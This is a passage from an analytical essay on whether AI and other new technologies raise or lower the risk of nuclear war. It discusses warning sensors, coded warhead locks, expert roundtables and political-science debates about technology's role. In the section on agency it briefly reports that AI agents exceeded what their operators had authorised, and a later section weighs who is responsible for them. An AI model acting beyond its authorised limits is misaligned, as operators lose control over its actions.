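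The record also reflects the caution of people who took the nuclear danger seriously. President Putin announced a special alert for Russia's nuclear forces early in the war in Ukraine, and in the autumn of 2022 the Biden administration was seriously worried that Russia would use a battlefield nuclear weapon. Trinkunas and Lin, drawing on the political scientist Janice Stein, describe how Washington clarified the limits of its military aid and gradually tested what Russia would tolerate. Escalation might have looked different if the same weapons had arrived all at once. The limits also encouraged Ukraine to build its own cruise missiles and heavy drones, so in this case nuclear deterrence increased Ukraine's reliance on new technology.

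Finally, one war is a small sample. Even if the conflict had carried an alarmingly high 10 per cent chance of nuclear use each year, the chance of getting through four years without it would have been about 66 per cent. No nuclear use was therefore the most likely outcome whether the risk was tiny or that high.

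## The case that the same technologies can lower nuclear risk

Those who argue that new technologies can lower nuclear risk point to the faults in existing nuclear systems. Sensors malfunction, much of the American equipment dates from the 1980s, and a leader may have only minutes to judge a warning. Even an imperfect tool lowers nuclear risk if the system makes fewer dangerous mistakes with it than without it.

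Most recent writing on AI and nuclear weapons is pessimistic, according to Herbert Lin (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*. This is a rough measure, because his chatbot-assisted search left out military writers and work on arms control. Lin, who also wrote the pessimistic introduction with Trinkunas, thinks the worries are well founded but cover only a small part of the subject. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, adds that they rest on strong negative assumptions about how armed forces behave under uncertainty. He argues that the known dangers of AI might instead make commanders more careful about where they use it. He concedes that nobody yet has the evidence to settle the matter, because the use of AI in nuclear forces is still at too early a stage.

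### Fewer false alarms and safer communications

Sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one picture, can guard against false alarms if the sensors fail independently. Suppose that in any given hour an infrared satellite and a radar each have a one in 1,000 chance of falsely showing a missile, for unrelated reasons. The chance that both do so in the same hour is one in a million. Requiring both to agree therefore removes nearly all of these false alarms, but it also means missing an attack that only one of them detects.

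The American system already has a rule of this kind, and software can extend the principle to many more sources. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe Pathfinder, a program at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. Operators previously had to work with data in separate systems.

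Whether sensor fusion works as a safeguard depends on how the program combines the data. It can require sensors to agree, or it can add up weak signals from many sensors until the total passes a threshold. The second method may catch an attack that no single sensor would reveal, but it can also turn several small errors into a false alarm.

Independence can also fail. In November 1979 someone mistakenly loaded a training tape into an operational American warning computer, which then reported an attack. Lin points out that a realistic tape supplies all the sensor data a real attack would. An AI system relying on those data alone would almost certainly have treated the attack as real. Rejecting the alarm required someone who could look beyond the sensor data.

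In a paper in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Austin Long, a former deputy director for strategic stability on the Pentagon's Joint Staff, proposes that the software combine sensor readings with records of earlier launches and intelligence on the rival's nuclear readiness and patrols. He thinks the risk of an AI false alarm is "likely modest" compared with the risk from today's partly automated system, but he gives no figures. The extra intelligence would help most in peacetime, when quiet at a rival's bases would suggest that an alarm was false. In a crisis, the rival may have put its forces on alert for defensive reasons, and the same intelligence would then make a false alarm look more credible.

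Technology could also protect the links that carry orders, so that leaders have less reason to fear losing contact with their nuclear forces. Long suggests that AI could find new routes for launch messages after an attack had broken the usual ones. Engineers developed early forms of packet switching, the internet's method of sending data in small pieces, for such conditions. AI can also search command software for weaknesses that engineers can then repair. Attackers can run similar searches, so the defender gains only if it finds and repairs the flaws first.

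### More time, other weapons and better verification

Suppose a missile will land in 25 minutes and officers need eight of those minutes to assess the warning. Software that cuts the assessment to three minutes gives the president five more minutes to question advisers, call the rival's leader or wait for another radar reading.

AI already saves time in ordinary intelligence work. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the American government, uses machine learning for much of the initial processing because it receives more images than people can examine. Long thinks this may prevent errors like the one in 1999, when the United States mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during its war against Yugoslavia. The bombing caused a confrontation between two nuclear powers, although it involved no nuclear weapons.

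Better conventional weapons might make nuclear use less tempting. A leader who is losing a war may see a small nuclear strike as the only way to stop the enemy's advance. Missiles or drones accurate enough to stop the advance would offer an alternative, and Durkalec and colleagues count this among the effects that encourage restraint. This argument applies best to the side that has such weapons. A rival that cannot match them may rely more on its nuclear forces, particularly if the same missiles could destroy its nuclear launchers.

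Machine learning can help verify arms agreements, which can benefit both sides. To trust a limit on missiles, each government needs a way to count the other's. Satellites photograph bases, silos and shipyards repeatedly, and a machine-learning program can compare each new image with earlier ones and flag changes such as fresh digging or an unfamiliar vehicle. Analysts then examine the flagged images, and inspectors can visit the site if the agreement allows it. A government that trusts the count has less reason to assume the worst and build more weapons.

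Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, describe a technological arms race between visibility and invisibility, in which AI may help states hide their own weapons programmes as well as detect those of others. There is also less to verify since New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Software can make a new agreement easier to verify, but governments would still have to negotiate one.

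### What coded locks on warheads achieved

The best historical precedent for the stabilising view is the permissive action link, the coded lock on most American nuclear weapons.

The United States developed these locks because it had placed nuclear weapons with allied forces in Europe. American law required the weapons to stay in American custody, but members of Congress who toured the bases in late 1960 doubted that they did. On one runway, an allied pilot sat in an aircraft carrying fully operational nuclear weapons, and the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if the plane took off without permission, and Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist advising the visitors, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

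At a secret hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1962, its chairman, Chet Holifield, called the American role "just a token custody." He feared sabotage, seizure of the weapons or a "Colonel's Revolt" in an unstable allied country. A mailing-list post, *When your security is too secure*, mentions another concern, that Warsaw Pact troops might overrun a base before anyone could use or remove its weapons.

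President Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether for American or allied forces, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). An attached memo from Jerome Wiesner, his science adviser, listed four possible aims, from the easiest to the hardest:

- stopping a single mentally disturbed person;
- meeting the legal and political requirements of American control;
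- preventing unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis or battle;
- making a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that had seized it.

Wiesner thought the locks then available would probably stop a lone individual and would deter unauthorised use by troops. The last aim would require a weapon that destroyed itself if anyone tried to bypass the lock, and engineers had not yet developed one.

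The first locks on bombs and longer-range missiles were electromechanical switches that kept the weapon inoperable until they received a preset number. Wiesner proposed a mechanical combination lock for some bombs that engineers could not easily refit. It would cover the socket for an arming plug, which the weapon needed to work. Guards would keep the plugs in safes that could destroy their contents. Later locks took codes of six and then twelve digits. The more advanced ones disabled the weapon after too many wrong attempts or if someone tampered with it.

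General Lyman Lemnitzer, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, accepted that the locks were useful against misuse by other countries. But he told the committee that American forces might find their weapons "inoperative because of destruction of a headquarters" or a failure of communications, which is another example of the always/never conflict. Wiesner's partial answer was that any level of command could hold the code, and in an emergency a headquarters could release it to the American officer guarding the weapon. This would make the weapons as ready for use as before, but it would also remove most of the protection the locks added.

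Adoption was slow and uneven. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (August 1963) put off a decision on fitting the locks to the Minuteman, a land-based American missile. In 1974, during a conflict between two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, the American defence secretary learned that many battlefield weapons still had no locks and that some commanders in those countries wanted the weapons. It took two more years to fit the remaining locks. Submarines long relied instead on procedures that involved much of the crew, partly because no foreign troops had access to their weapons and radio contact was unreliable.

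The popular story that the secret code for American land-based missiles was eight zeros confuses permissive action links, which lock the warheads, with separate "use control systems" (Bellovin, 2004, *The secret code is 00000000*). It is therefore poor evidence against the warhead locks, though it illustrates that an organisation can undermine any lock by choosing a useless code.

The public record shows no unauthorised nuclear detonation before or after the locks were introduced, so nobody can count how many they prevented. They did make unauthorised use much harder. They offered no protection against a president who believed a false alarm, because that president could issue a valid order along with the codes. Engineers built separate safety devices as the main protection against accidents such as fires and crashes. The Department of Energy's *Use Control* sets a modest aim even against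 unauthorised use, defining such measures as "precluding or delaying" a detonation while still allowing timely authorised use.

The locks gave rivals almost nothing to fear, since a lock on an American bomb does not threaten a Russian missile. American officials offered to share the idea with the Soviet Union as early as 1971, but the Soviets were not interested. The locks also made it easier to disperse weapons in a crisis, because commanders could do so without giving up control. Dispersal protects the weapons from attack, but Durkalec and colleagues warned that it can look like preparation for war.

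Lin sees a similar role for AI in controlling access to weapons. The Pentagon continuously checks the conduct, health and finances of people with nuclear duties, and software could flag worrying information for a person to review. It could also recognise staff by the way they walk. Like the locks, these tools address the danger from insiders, but a reliable officer flagged by mistake could be removed from duty.

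### Lin's method for judging each use

Locks and warning software carry very different risks, so Lin judges each use of AI separately, using six conditions that make a use less risky. The table applies these conditions to software that schedules part replacements and to software that decides whether an attack is under way. Lin discusses maintenance as a safer use, and the 1979 case shows his doubts about attack assessment, but the row-by-row comparison goes further than he does.

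| Condition | Maintenance scheduling | Attack assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes have small consequences | Usually: a missile spends an extra day in repair | No: a mistake could start a nuclear war |
| Civilian companies do similar work | Yes: many predict when machines will fail | Partly: they combine sensor data, but not to detect nuclear attacks |
| People have time to review the output | Yes: days or weeks | No: minutes |
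| The facts show whether the output was right | Yes: inspectors can examine the part | Rarely: tests show missile launches, but not nuclear attacks |
| The rest of the system works without the AI | Yes: crews can return to a fixed schedule | Only if the older procedures and trained staff remain |
| Other safeguards can limit the harm | Yes: inspections and spare parts | Before a launch, perhaps; nobody can recall a land-based missile |

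Maintenance does well on every row of the table, but even this use needs a narrow definition. Software that misjudged a part preventing accidental detonation could make such a detonation more likely. If it made the same mistake about every missile of one type, much of a state's second-strike force could fail at once.

Lin says the six conditions measure different things and do not fit on a single scale. He advises policymakers to consider them together, and says a use makes more sense the more of them it meets. But a simple count gives the stakes no more weight than the existence of a civilian equivalent. A use could meet five conditions and still be unacceptable because failing the remaining one would be catastrophic.

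He also insists that the answer depends on a country's nuclear posture. Giving up silo-based missiles, for example, would reduce the danger from false warnings, though he takes no position on whether the United States should do so.

### What the experts favoured in February 2026

On 10 February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk and paid for the event, brought together more than 60 people from government, industry, research and philanthropy. Participants thought the risk depends on the task, so debate between "pro-AI" and "anti-AI" camps was unhelpful. They sorted possible nuclear uses into eight groups: research, monitoring, decision-making, planning, communications, maintenance, managing forces and directing them.

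The Federation of American Scientists drew on the discussion to list uses to try first, including maintenance, logistics, finding weaknesses in software, spotting anomalies, sorting satellite images and some support for verification. Participants thought using AI to advise leaders during a nuclear crisis would be much more dangerous. The federation also recommended barriers against "function creep", in which a tool approved for support work gradually moves into more sensitive decisions. Each move would require new review, testing and authorisation.

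There is less agreement about early warning. The roundtable summary warns that using AI to combine early-warning data may increase the risk of accidental error, while Long's paper for the same event calls that risk modest. *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), from the Federation of American Scientists, summarises an earlier workshop where participants treated early warning as a low-stakes use. They were thinking of older, rule-based software that combines streams of data, and they became more worried when the discussion turned to systems that generate new content. Some of the disagreement therefore arises because "early warning" can mean either organising sensor data or concluding that an attack has begun.

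These findings are informed opinion, and nobody tested the proposed uses at either meeting. But they show that people worried about nuclear risk can agree on several uses they would welcome.

### How well the case survives its objections

Sensors that reassure one state may alarm its rival. Long observes that much American military targeting, both nuclear and conventional, is based on images processed with machine learning. Software that counts launchers for an arms agreement could therefore also help find them in a war. Lin has a similar worry about AI and advanced sensors that locate submarines.

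Supporters can reply that many of the proposed tools, such as locks, maintenance programs and spare communications routes, pose no such threat because they do not reveal where a rival keeps its missiles. This reply is good for those tools but weaker for satellites and image analysis, because the rival cannot see what the software is for. The 2025 workshop warned that governments may assume the worst, for instance that an enemy has connected its warning sensors to an automatic launch system.

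Scarce data are another problem. Horowitz warns that a missile-detection program trained on too few examples could be dangerous if its users trusted it too much. Simulation can make up for only some of the missing data. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* states that no current model or simulation captures the complexity of the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis, and that wargames and exercises are crucial but not enough.

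Long answers that warning systems have extensive records of past missile launches. Tests, space launches and conventional wars keep adding to these records, which support using AI to recognise a missile and estimate its path, but not to judge whether a government has begun a nuclear war, because no such records exist for that.

The hardest objection is that commanders could use the five minutes saved in the earlier example to respond sooner, rather than give the president more time to decide. STRATCOM's 2025 posture statement, quoted by Mishra and Reiner, says that AI will "enable and accelerate human decision-making", which suggests a faster response. Participants at the 2025 workshop feared that AI could shorten the time for decisions by encouraging leaders to act quickly. At the 2026 roundtable, one panellist defended delay because slow human channels such as diplomacy give a crisis a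 chance to calm down.

A government could require its officers to spend the minutes saved by AI on deliberation, but a rival's faster forces would put pressure on it to drop the rule. Giving up launch on warning, which requires no AI, would give leaders far more time than faster software could. The 2025 workshop recommended comparing each AI proposal with changes in doctrine, organisation or simpler technology that might achieve the same result at less risk.

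Horowitz expects governments that are confident their nuclear forces can survive an attack to make the safest choices, because they have the least reason to take risks with AI. A government that doubts its ability to retaliate has the most to gain from better warning and communications. But it also has the strongest incentive to install these systems before they are reliable and to use the time they save to launch sooner.

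## The case that political choices decide, because technology has no agency

If Horowitz is right that secure governments will handle AI carefully and frightened ones will not, the same software could be fairly safe in one country and dangerous in another. Supporters of the political-choice view apply this reasoning to every new technology.

Their argument has four steps:

1. A technology has no aims of its own.
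2. The same device has had opposite effects under different policies.
3. The risk therefore comes from decisions about posture (how a state deploys its nuclear forces and how ready it keeps them), doctrine (its plans for using them) and which new systems to deploy.
4. Rules should therefore govern how states use technologies.

Few people would dispute step 1 for a missile or a radar. Step 2 also has good support. The same satellite images can help arms inspectors or bombers, and the danger of a false alarm depends on whether a government plans to launch on warning.

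Step 3 does not follow from the first two. If a drug cures some patients and harms others, the doctor's choice of patient matters a great deal, but the drug still has an effect. To show that technology adds no risk of its own, a researcher would have to find cases in which the technology changed but the policy and the risk did not. Step 4 is another unsupported inference, because rules on equipment can be easier to enforce than rules on its use. For example, inspectors can count missiles in silos but cannot see what a president intends to do with them.

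### Railways, rifles, tanks and nuclear weapons

Political scientists argued for decades about whether technology causes war before they turned to AI. Offence-defence theory holds that war is more likely when technology makes attacking easier than defending, or when leaders believe it does. Schelling's fear of surprise attack follows a similar logic. In *War and the Engineers* (2008, first published 2005), Keir Lieber tests the theory against history and rejects it.

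Lieber examines four technologies. Railways and tanks made armies more mobile, while the rifles and artillery of the late nineteenth century, and later nuclear weapons, increased firepower. According to the theory, mobility should help attackers and firepower should help defenders. In a review of *War and the Engineers*, Pavelec (2009) writes that Lieber looks at both the military and political outcomes of each technology. The theory is right only if its predictions about both are correct, since an invention that transformed battles could still have had little influence on leaders' decisions to go to war.

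The evidence fits the theory badly. Damon Coletta of the US Air Force Academy, in another review of *War and the Engineers*, explains that states could use mobility to defend as well as to attack, and that they found ways around firepower through new tactics in conventional war and brinkmanship in the nuclear age. In *Grasping the Technological Peace*, an earlier article on the same four technologies, Lieber (2000) allowed that technology sometimes favours one side, but concluded that "perceptions of a technological balance have little effect on the likelihood of war." His alternative is "technological opportunism", the idea that states exploit whatever tools they have to pursue aims they already hold.

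The finding about perceptions matters most for nuclear risk, because a mistaken belief about a rival's sensors can make a state fear a disarming strike. If such beliefs have rarely led to war, much of the worry is misplaced.

Coletta mainly criticises Lieber for separating equipment from the doctrine and organisation that make it useful. Lieber defends this choice by arguing that equipment is easier to measure and that powerful armies quickly learn to use what they have. Coletta cites research describing Germany's long effort to reorganise and experiment between the world wars before the tank proved effective in 1940. If a weapon has a large effect only with the right doctrine, a study of the weapon alone will find little effect. This criticism supports the political-choice view in one way, because governments and armies choose their doctrines, but it also means that Lieber has not shown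 that equipment makes no difference.

Lieber's cases also differ greatly from the situation in a modern warning centre. Three of his four technologies are conventional, and a general waiting for troop trains had days to reconsider, unlike a president who must decide within minutes. His evidence therefore bears more on whether technology leads governments to plan wars than on whether it leads them to misread an alarm.

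### Technology as an intervening variable

In *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks* (2019), the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge turns from the outbreak of war, which Lieber studied, to what happens once fighting has begun. She examines whether new technologies caused escalation that leaders would otherwise have avoided, and concludes that they were more likely an intervening variable, standing between a cause and its effect.

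Suppose a government fears losing a conventional war and decides to threaten nuclear use. It looks for a weapon that would make the threat believable, builds it and then makes the threat. The weapon may have been necessary, but the decision came first. Talmadge calls technology "a sometimes necessary, but rarely sufficient, condition for escalation".

*Article Review 137* (Grauer, 2020) describes a study of three kinds of Cold War technology: nuclear weapons, precision targeting and the means to attack an enemy's command system. The study found that these technologies rarely created reasons to escalate by themselves. Political and military leaders had chosen to develop them, and the technologies tended to speed up pressures that came from elsewhere.

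In 1954, NATO adopted MC 48, a strategy that relied on massive retaliation, the threat to answer an attack with very large nuclear strikes. According to *The People Behind the Guns*, a South Asian Voices review of Talmadge's article, the technology needed to carry out the threat was still rudimentary at the time. As the technology improved and NATO became more able to carry out the threat, policymakers grew more cautious about escalation. If better weapons had been driving the threats, the threats should have grown as the weapons improved.

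This is good evidence that a new capability does not automatically make leaders bolder. But Soviet nuclear forces were also growing in those years, and NATO governments may have become cautious because they had more to fear from retaliation. In that case technology did influence their decisions, by making escalation more dangerous.

In a later talk, *Assessing the Role of Emerging Technologies in Wartime Nuclear Escalation Risk*, Talmadge (2023) presented preliminary results from a wider set of past conflicts. Where new technology and escalation were linked, policymakers had usually created the link on purpose, and mistakes or accidents were seldom responsible. This counts against stories like the imagined war over an island, in which neither government intends the escalation. She also acknowledged that the problem is hard, because researchers must estimate how something that does not yet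 exist will affect something that almost never happens.

None of the Cold War cases ended in nuclear war, so they show how leaders responded to pressure and made threats, but not what leads a government to use a nuclear weapon. Talmadge's own formula also gives technology controls a larger role than the slogan that technology has no agency implies. If a technology is necessary for a certain kind of escalation, doing without it would prevent that escalation as surely as a change of policy would.

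South Asia provides two further tests. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistan sent forces into the Kargil area of Kashmir. South Asian Voices notes that the operation followed an old plan and served political aims that predated the bomb, such as drawing international attention to Kashmir. In 2019, after an attack on its forces at Pulwama, India escalated by bombing a target inside Pakistan. It did so before its air force had the French Rafale fighter, which officials expected to be a "game-changer".

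The second case shows that India did not need the newest aircraft to escalate, but it cannot show that the crisis would have gone the same way with the Rafale in service. Narendra Modi, the prime minister, later complained that India had felt the Rafale's absence in the air battle that followed, so he evidently thought it would have made a difference.

The review also casts doubt on whether Cold War lessons fully apply to South Asia. India and Pakistan often skirmish along their disputed border, and Pakistan is the weaker power. Even a modest Indian improvement, such as the S-400 air defence system, could make Pakistan fear that India might strike first and then stop most of the retaliation. Technology would therefore have more influence there than it had between the superpowers, even though the dispute over Kashmir remains political.

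### Whose ambitions make a weapon dangerous

Matthew Kroenig (2021), in *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?*, also gives politics more weight than technology, but his conclusion is more partisan. He complains that most writing on the subject treats states as identical "black boxes" and ignores what the United States, China and Russia each want. He argues that new weapons will mostly reinforce peace in the hands of the United States and its allies, which benefit from the existing order, but are dangerous in the hands of Russia or China, which want to change it. He expects the gravest risk to be the escalation of a Russian or Chinese attack on a vulnerable American ally.

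As evidence, he cites a data set on international crises in which Moscow started 13 of the 17 Cold War crises between the Soviet Union and its nuclear-armed opponents. He also rejects the idea that a state must use its nuclear weapons or lose them. A government that fears a disarming strike has other options in a crisis, all less risky than starting a nuclear war.

The point about other options usefully corrects the simple calculation behind Schelling's fear, in which each side either waits or strikes. A frightened government can also disperse its missiles, call its rival or offer a concession. But these options take time, and the view that technology is destabilising is largely about technologies that reduce the time available.

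Kroenig's crisis data show who began the confrontations, but not whether the weapons of the period made them more dangerous once they had started. His policy also depends on rivals sharing his view of American intentions. He finds it extremely difficult to imagine Washington using a new military advantage to attack Russia or China. But a Russian planner who sees American missiles and sensors improve has no reason to rely on that judgement, and may raise the alert level of Russian forces even if Kroenig is right.

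He recommends that the United States and its allies keep their technological lead and prevent destabilising weapons from spreading to revisionist powers. This is quite different from shared rules on use. People who agree that politics decides can therefore disagree about whether to restrain a technology, share it or race for it. Coletta observes that sceptics of arms control will also find support in Lieber, because a ban on equipment achieves little if equipment does not cause wars.

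### Why Singer blames people and still worries about AI

Peter W. Singer, who writes on technology and war, applies the argument to AI in a June 2026 essay in AI Frontiers. He argues that no government is likely to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but that AI is making people more likely to start a nuclear war.

Singer has several reasons for the first claim. There is no training data for fighting a nuclear war, and nobody has made AI systems that reliably resist an enemy tampering with their inputs. American defence legislation for fiscal year 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop. Above all, Singer thinks political leaders trust their own judgement too much to give up the most important decision of their lives. Authoritarian leaders are even less inclined to share power, and in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission has the authority to launch.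 Singer therefore thinks the pledge Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made in 2024 was easy, since it ruled out something neither would have considered. He thinks experiments in which language models play national leaders test a situation that governments will not allow.

Singer adds that armed forces have little need for AI in nuclear operations. In the 2026 war on Iran, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in four weeks, and AI helped them repeatedly find targets, attack them and check the results. Nuclear plans, by contrast, mostly cover large targets that planners have selected in advance. He also cites a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI-related projects, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

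The argument from self-confidence is persuasive about the final order but less so about everything before it, because a leader who insists on deciding personally still depends on assessments that software may have shaped. The Chinese requests are published documents, and a government would have good reason to keep nuclear command projects out of them. Soviet leaders also built the partly automatic Perimeter system, so not every government has found automation unthinkable.

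Singer's second claim rests on three mechanisms, one of which is an arms race that makes everyone feel less secure. Between 1908 and 1912 Germany launched 17 large warships to Britain's 29, about 59 per cent as many, and still posed a serious threat. China has deterred the United States with roughly 600 warheads to its 3,700, or 16 per cent as many. Policymakers seem unwilling to accept any such gap in AI because they fear that whoever falls behind will never catch up.

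Another mechanism is miscalculation. Rivals could count battleships and missiles, though they sometimes counted badly. In the 1950s Americans believed that the Soviet Union was ahead first in bombers and then in missiles, but it was ahead in neither. AI is harder to assess because a government can estimate the size of a rival's data centres but cannot tell how well the rival's software would perform in battle, which the rival has every reason to hide. Singer thinks that the first collision between two military AI systems will probably happen in a real confrontation, where neither side will know what to expect.

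Singer's example of a dangerous mistake is the First World War. He writes that before 1914, a belief that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker helped drive the rush to war, and the weapons then turned out to favour the defender. Lieber examined the same period and concluded that such beliefs had little effect. Both men put politics before technology, but they disagree about whether beliefs about weapons can cause a war. Singer's account implies that a new technology can contribute to war through what people wrongly believe about it, though his warning about miscalculation is overstated if Lieber is right.

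The last mechanism is speed. Singer repeats the claim that hypersonic gliders leave leaders less than ten minutes to respond, and adds that hurried leaders tend to settle on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban missile crisis, many of the most dangerous American proposals came in the early days, and leaders had time to discard them. He would rather see limits on hypersonic missiles than "purely symbolic measures" to keep AI out of nuclear weapons.

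This recommendation fits awkwardly with the claim that only decisions matter, since it would restrict a weapon because of its effect on the people who face it. Much of the lost time comes from the short distances that regional missiles fly, so an agreement on where states base them might save more time than a limit on speed.

### How policy can reverse the effect of a better sensor

A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows why the political-choice view is attractive. Suppose that

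mistaken launches per year = F × L × M

F is the average number of false alarms that reach a country's leaders each year. L is the chance that the country's policy permits launch on warning when an alarm arrives. M is the chance that everyone misses the error and the leader orders a launch.

At first the country has old sensors, and F is 0.5, or one serious false alarm every two years. Better sensors cut F to 0.1. But officers now trust the system more and hurry more, so M rises from 0.001 to 0.01.

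| Situation | F | L | M | Mistaken launches per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old sensors, launch on warning | 0.5 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.0005, or one in 2,000 years |
| Better sensors, launch on warning | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.001, or one in 1,000 years |
| Better sensors, no launch on warning | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |

The sensors are five times better, yet the risk has doubled. With fewer false alarms, the country's risk would be lower than before as long as M stayed below 0.005. Training and procedure could keep it there, and both are matters of choice. Giving up launch on warning does more, because it makes L zero and removes this path to war whatever happens to F and M. Other paths remain, including deliberate use and a mistaken belief that warheads have already landed.

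However, the formula treats L as a number that a government sets freely, but technology may raise it. New weapons that threaten a state's nuclear forces could do this, as Trinkunas and Lin warn. Good sensors could too, since a government that trusts its warning system may feel safer acting on it.

Suppose L starts at 0.1, because the government would allow launch on warning only in rare circumstances. With the old sensors, the expected number of mistaken launches is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.001, or 0.00005 a year. The new sensors cut F to 0.1, and this time M does not change. But the government now trusts its sensors and fears its rival's new missiles, so it adopts launch on warning as standard policy, and L becomes 1. The expected number of mistaken launches doubles to 0.0001 a year, although the sensors are better and the people are just as careful. A political decision raised the risk, but the government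 would not have made that decision without the new technology.

Multiplying averages can also make the danger look smaller than it is. Suppose one false alarm in ten arrives during a crisis. In calm periods L is 0 and M is 0.001, and in a crisis L is 1 and M is 0.01. Multiplying the average L of 0.1 by the average M of 0.0019 gives 0.00019 mistaken launches per alarm. The correct figure is 0.001, more than five times as high, because leaders are most willing to launch when they are most likely to miss an error. A policy that looks cautious on average may therefore offer little protection in a crisis.

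### Three meanings of "no agency"

The claim that technology has no agency can mean that a machine bears no moral responsibility, that it has no causal effect, or that it does only what its users chose. People often switch between these meanings without noticing.

The claim that technology has no agency is easy to accept if it means that the systems now supporting nuclear forces, such as radars, bear no moral responsibility. It is also a useful reminder, because officials could otherwise blame software for a disaster that resulted from their own decisions. But something can cause harm without being responsible for it, just as the bear at Duluth caused an alert for which it was not to blame.

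The statement is false as a claim about causes, and few supporters of the political-choice view hold it when they argue carefully. Talmadge says that technology is sometimes necessary for escalation, and Singer says that AI raises the risk of war. In a World Economic Forum (2018) article, Edward Geist, a nuclear security specialist at the research organisation RAND, worried that AI might convince leaders that they would lose if they hesitated. War would then become more likely "even though the humans are still quote-unquote in control".

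Some effects also follow from how a technology works, regardless of what anyone intends. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe modelled what happens when attackers and defenders both keep investing in cyber weapons. According to Grauer's summary, the investment helps attackers at first and defenders later. For precision-guided missiles, the advantage is likely to stay mainly with attackers. Each government can choose how much it spends but not which side the combined spending will favour.

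The remaining meaning of "technology has no agency" is that machines do nothing their users did not choose. How true this is depends on the machine. It is nearly true of a coded lock but less true of a large warning network, where a training tape can set off a false warning of attack that nobody intended. It is least true of machine-learning systems, because nobody writes down what they will do in each situation. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had gone beyond what their operators had authorised.

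### Choices that leaders inherit

Another objection is that technology can carry the decisions of one generation into the next. In his 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that the design of a machine or structure can settle a political question for as long as it lasts. He also thought that some technologies require a particular political arrangement. His clearest example was the atomic bomb, which is so destructive that any state possessing it needs a strict, centralised chain of command, however democratic the rest of its government.

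Missile silos illustrate the first of these ideas. The United States dug the silos for its Minuteman missiles in the 1960s, and each president since has faced the question of whether to launch the missiles on warning of an attack. A president can refuse, and could in principle close the silos. But the question arises from a design that others chose decades earlier, and the cost of replacing it discourages change.

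Winner's claim about the bomb is probably too strong. Nuclear weapons create pressure for central control, but states have responded with arrangements as different as Britain's letters to submarine captains and American coded locks.

In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied how such designs come about. Greater accuracy matters to strategic stability because a missile that lands close enough can destroy a silo. MacKenzie found that accuracy improved because particular engineers, companies and military offices wanted it and won the money for it, not as a natural result of technical progress, as many people had assumed. The makers of navigation equipment for airliners, who used similar instruments, stopped pursuing greater accuracy once it was good enough and worked on cost and reliability.

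This seems to support the political-choice view, since people made the missiles accurate and could have done otherwise. But presidents and their doctrines only partly determined those choices. Laboratories promoted what they could build, the air force and navy competed, and a widespread belief that accuracy would improve helped make it improve. By the time a president asked what the missiles could do, many smaller decisions had already narrowed the options. A theory that attributes nuclear risk to political choices has to include choices made in laboratories and purchasing offices, by people who may never have thought of themselves as setting nuclear policy.

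Other scholars question whether agency belongs to people or machines separately. The French sociologist Bruno Latour argued that a person holding a gun can do things that neither the person nor the gun would do alone, and may come to want things the person would not otherwise want. He therefore rejected both the slogan that guns kill people and the slogan that people kill people. In the same way, a president with six minutes, a screen full of missile tracks and a short list of prepared options is a different decision-maker from the same president with a week and a room full of advisers. Predicting how that president will decide requires studying the warning system and the person together.

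Critics of this approach fear that attributing agency to objects as well as people makes it harder to hold anyone to account. They have a point about responsibility, but an investigator can describe how a warning system influenced a decision and still hold the president, the designers and the officials who approved the system responsible for their own parts in it.

### Whether deploying a machine means choosing what it does

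Supporters of the political-choice view argue that people are responsible for the AI agents that exceeded their limits, because people designed those systems, decided that they were good enough to use and gave them access to networks. On this view, a general who connects an unpredictable program to a warning system can't use its unpredictability as an excuse, because the general could have refused to connect it.

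This answer is convincing about responsibility, but it needs care as a guide to prevention, because choosing to run a risk is different from choosing the resulting harm. Officials can weigh a risk properly only if they know roughly how large it is. The Pentagon expanded its list of approved AI suppliers in 2026 without expanding its capacity to evaluate the models, so its officials may be accepting risks they have not measured.

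The reply also widens the fourth step of the argument, because if deployment is the decisive choice, rules for commanders' behaviour in a crisis come too late. Governments would need to decide earlier how to test a system, which networks it may access, who can switch it off and what evidence would justify connecting it to nuclear command systems. They would also have to review those decisions when a supplier updates the software, because an update can change a system's behaviour without any new decision by the people who rely on it.

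Some choices also belong to other governments. A state may keep AI out of its nuclear forces and still face a rival that uses it, and competition may make restraint hard to sustain. The state can give up launch on warning on its own, but it cannot control how well a rival's sensors will track its submarines.

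## Whether AI can find hidden nuclear forces

If AI can find submarines and mobile launchers, second-strike forces become less secure, even if nobody bought the sensors for that purpose. Technology would then change the nuclear balance whatever governments intended, and the view that political choices decide nuclear risk would be wrong about an important case.

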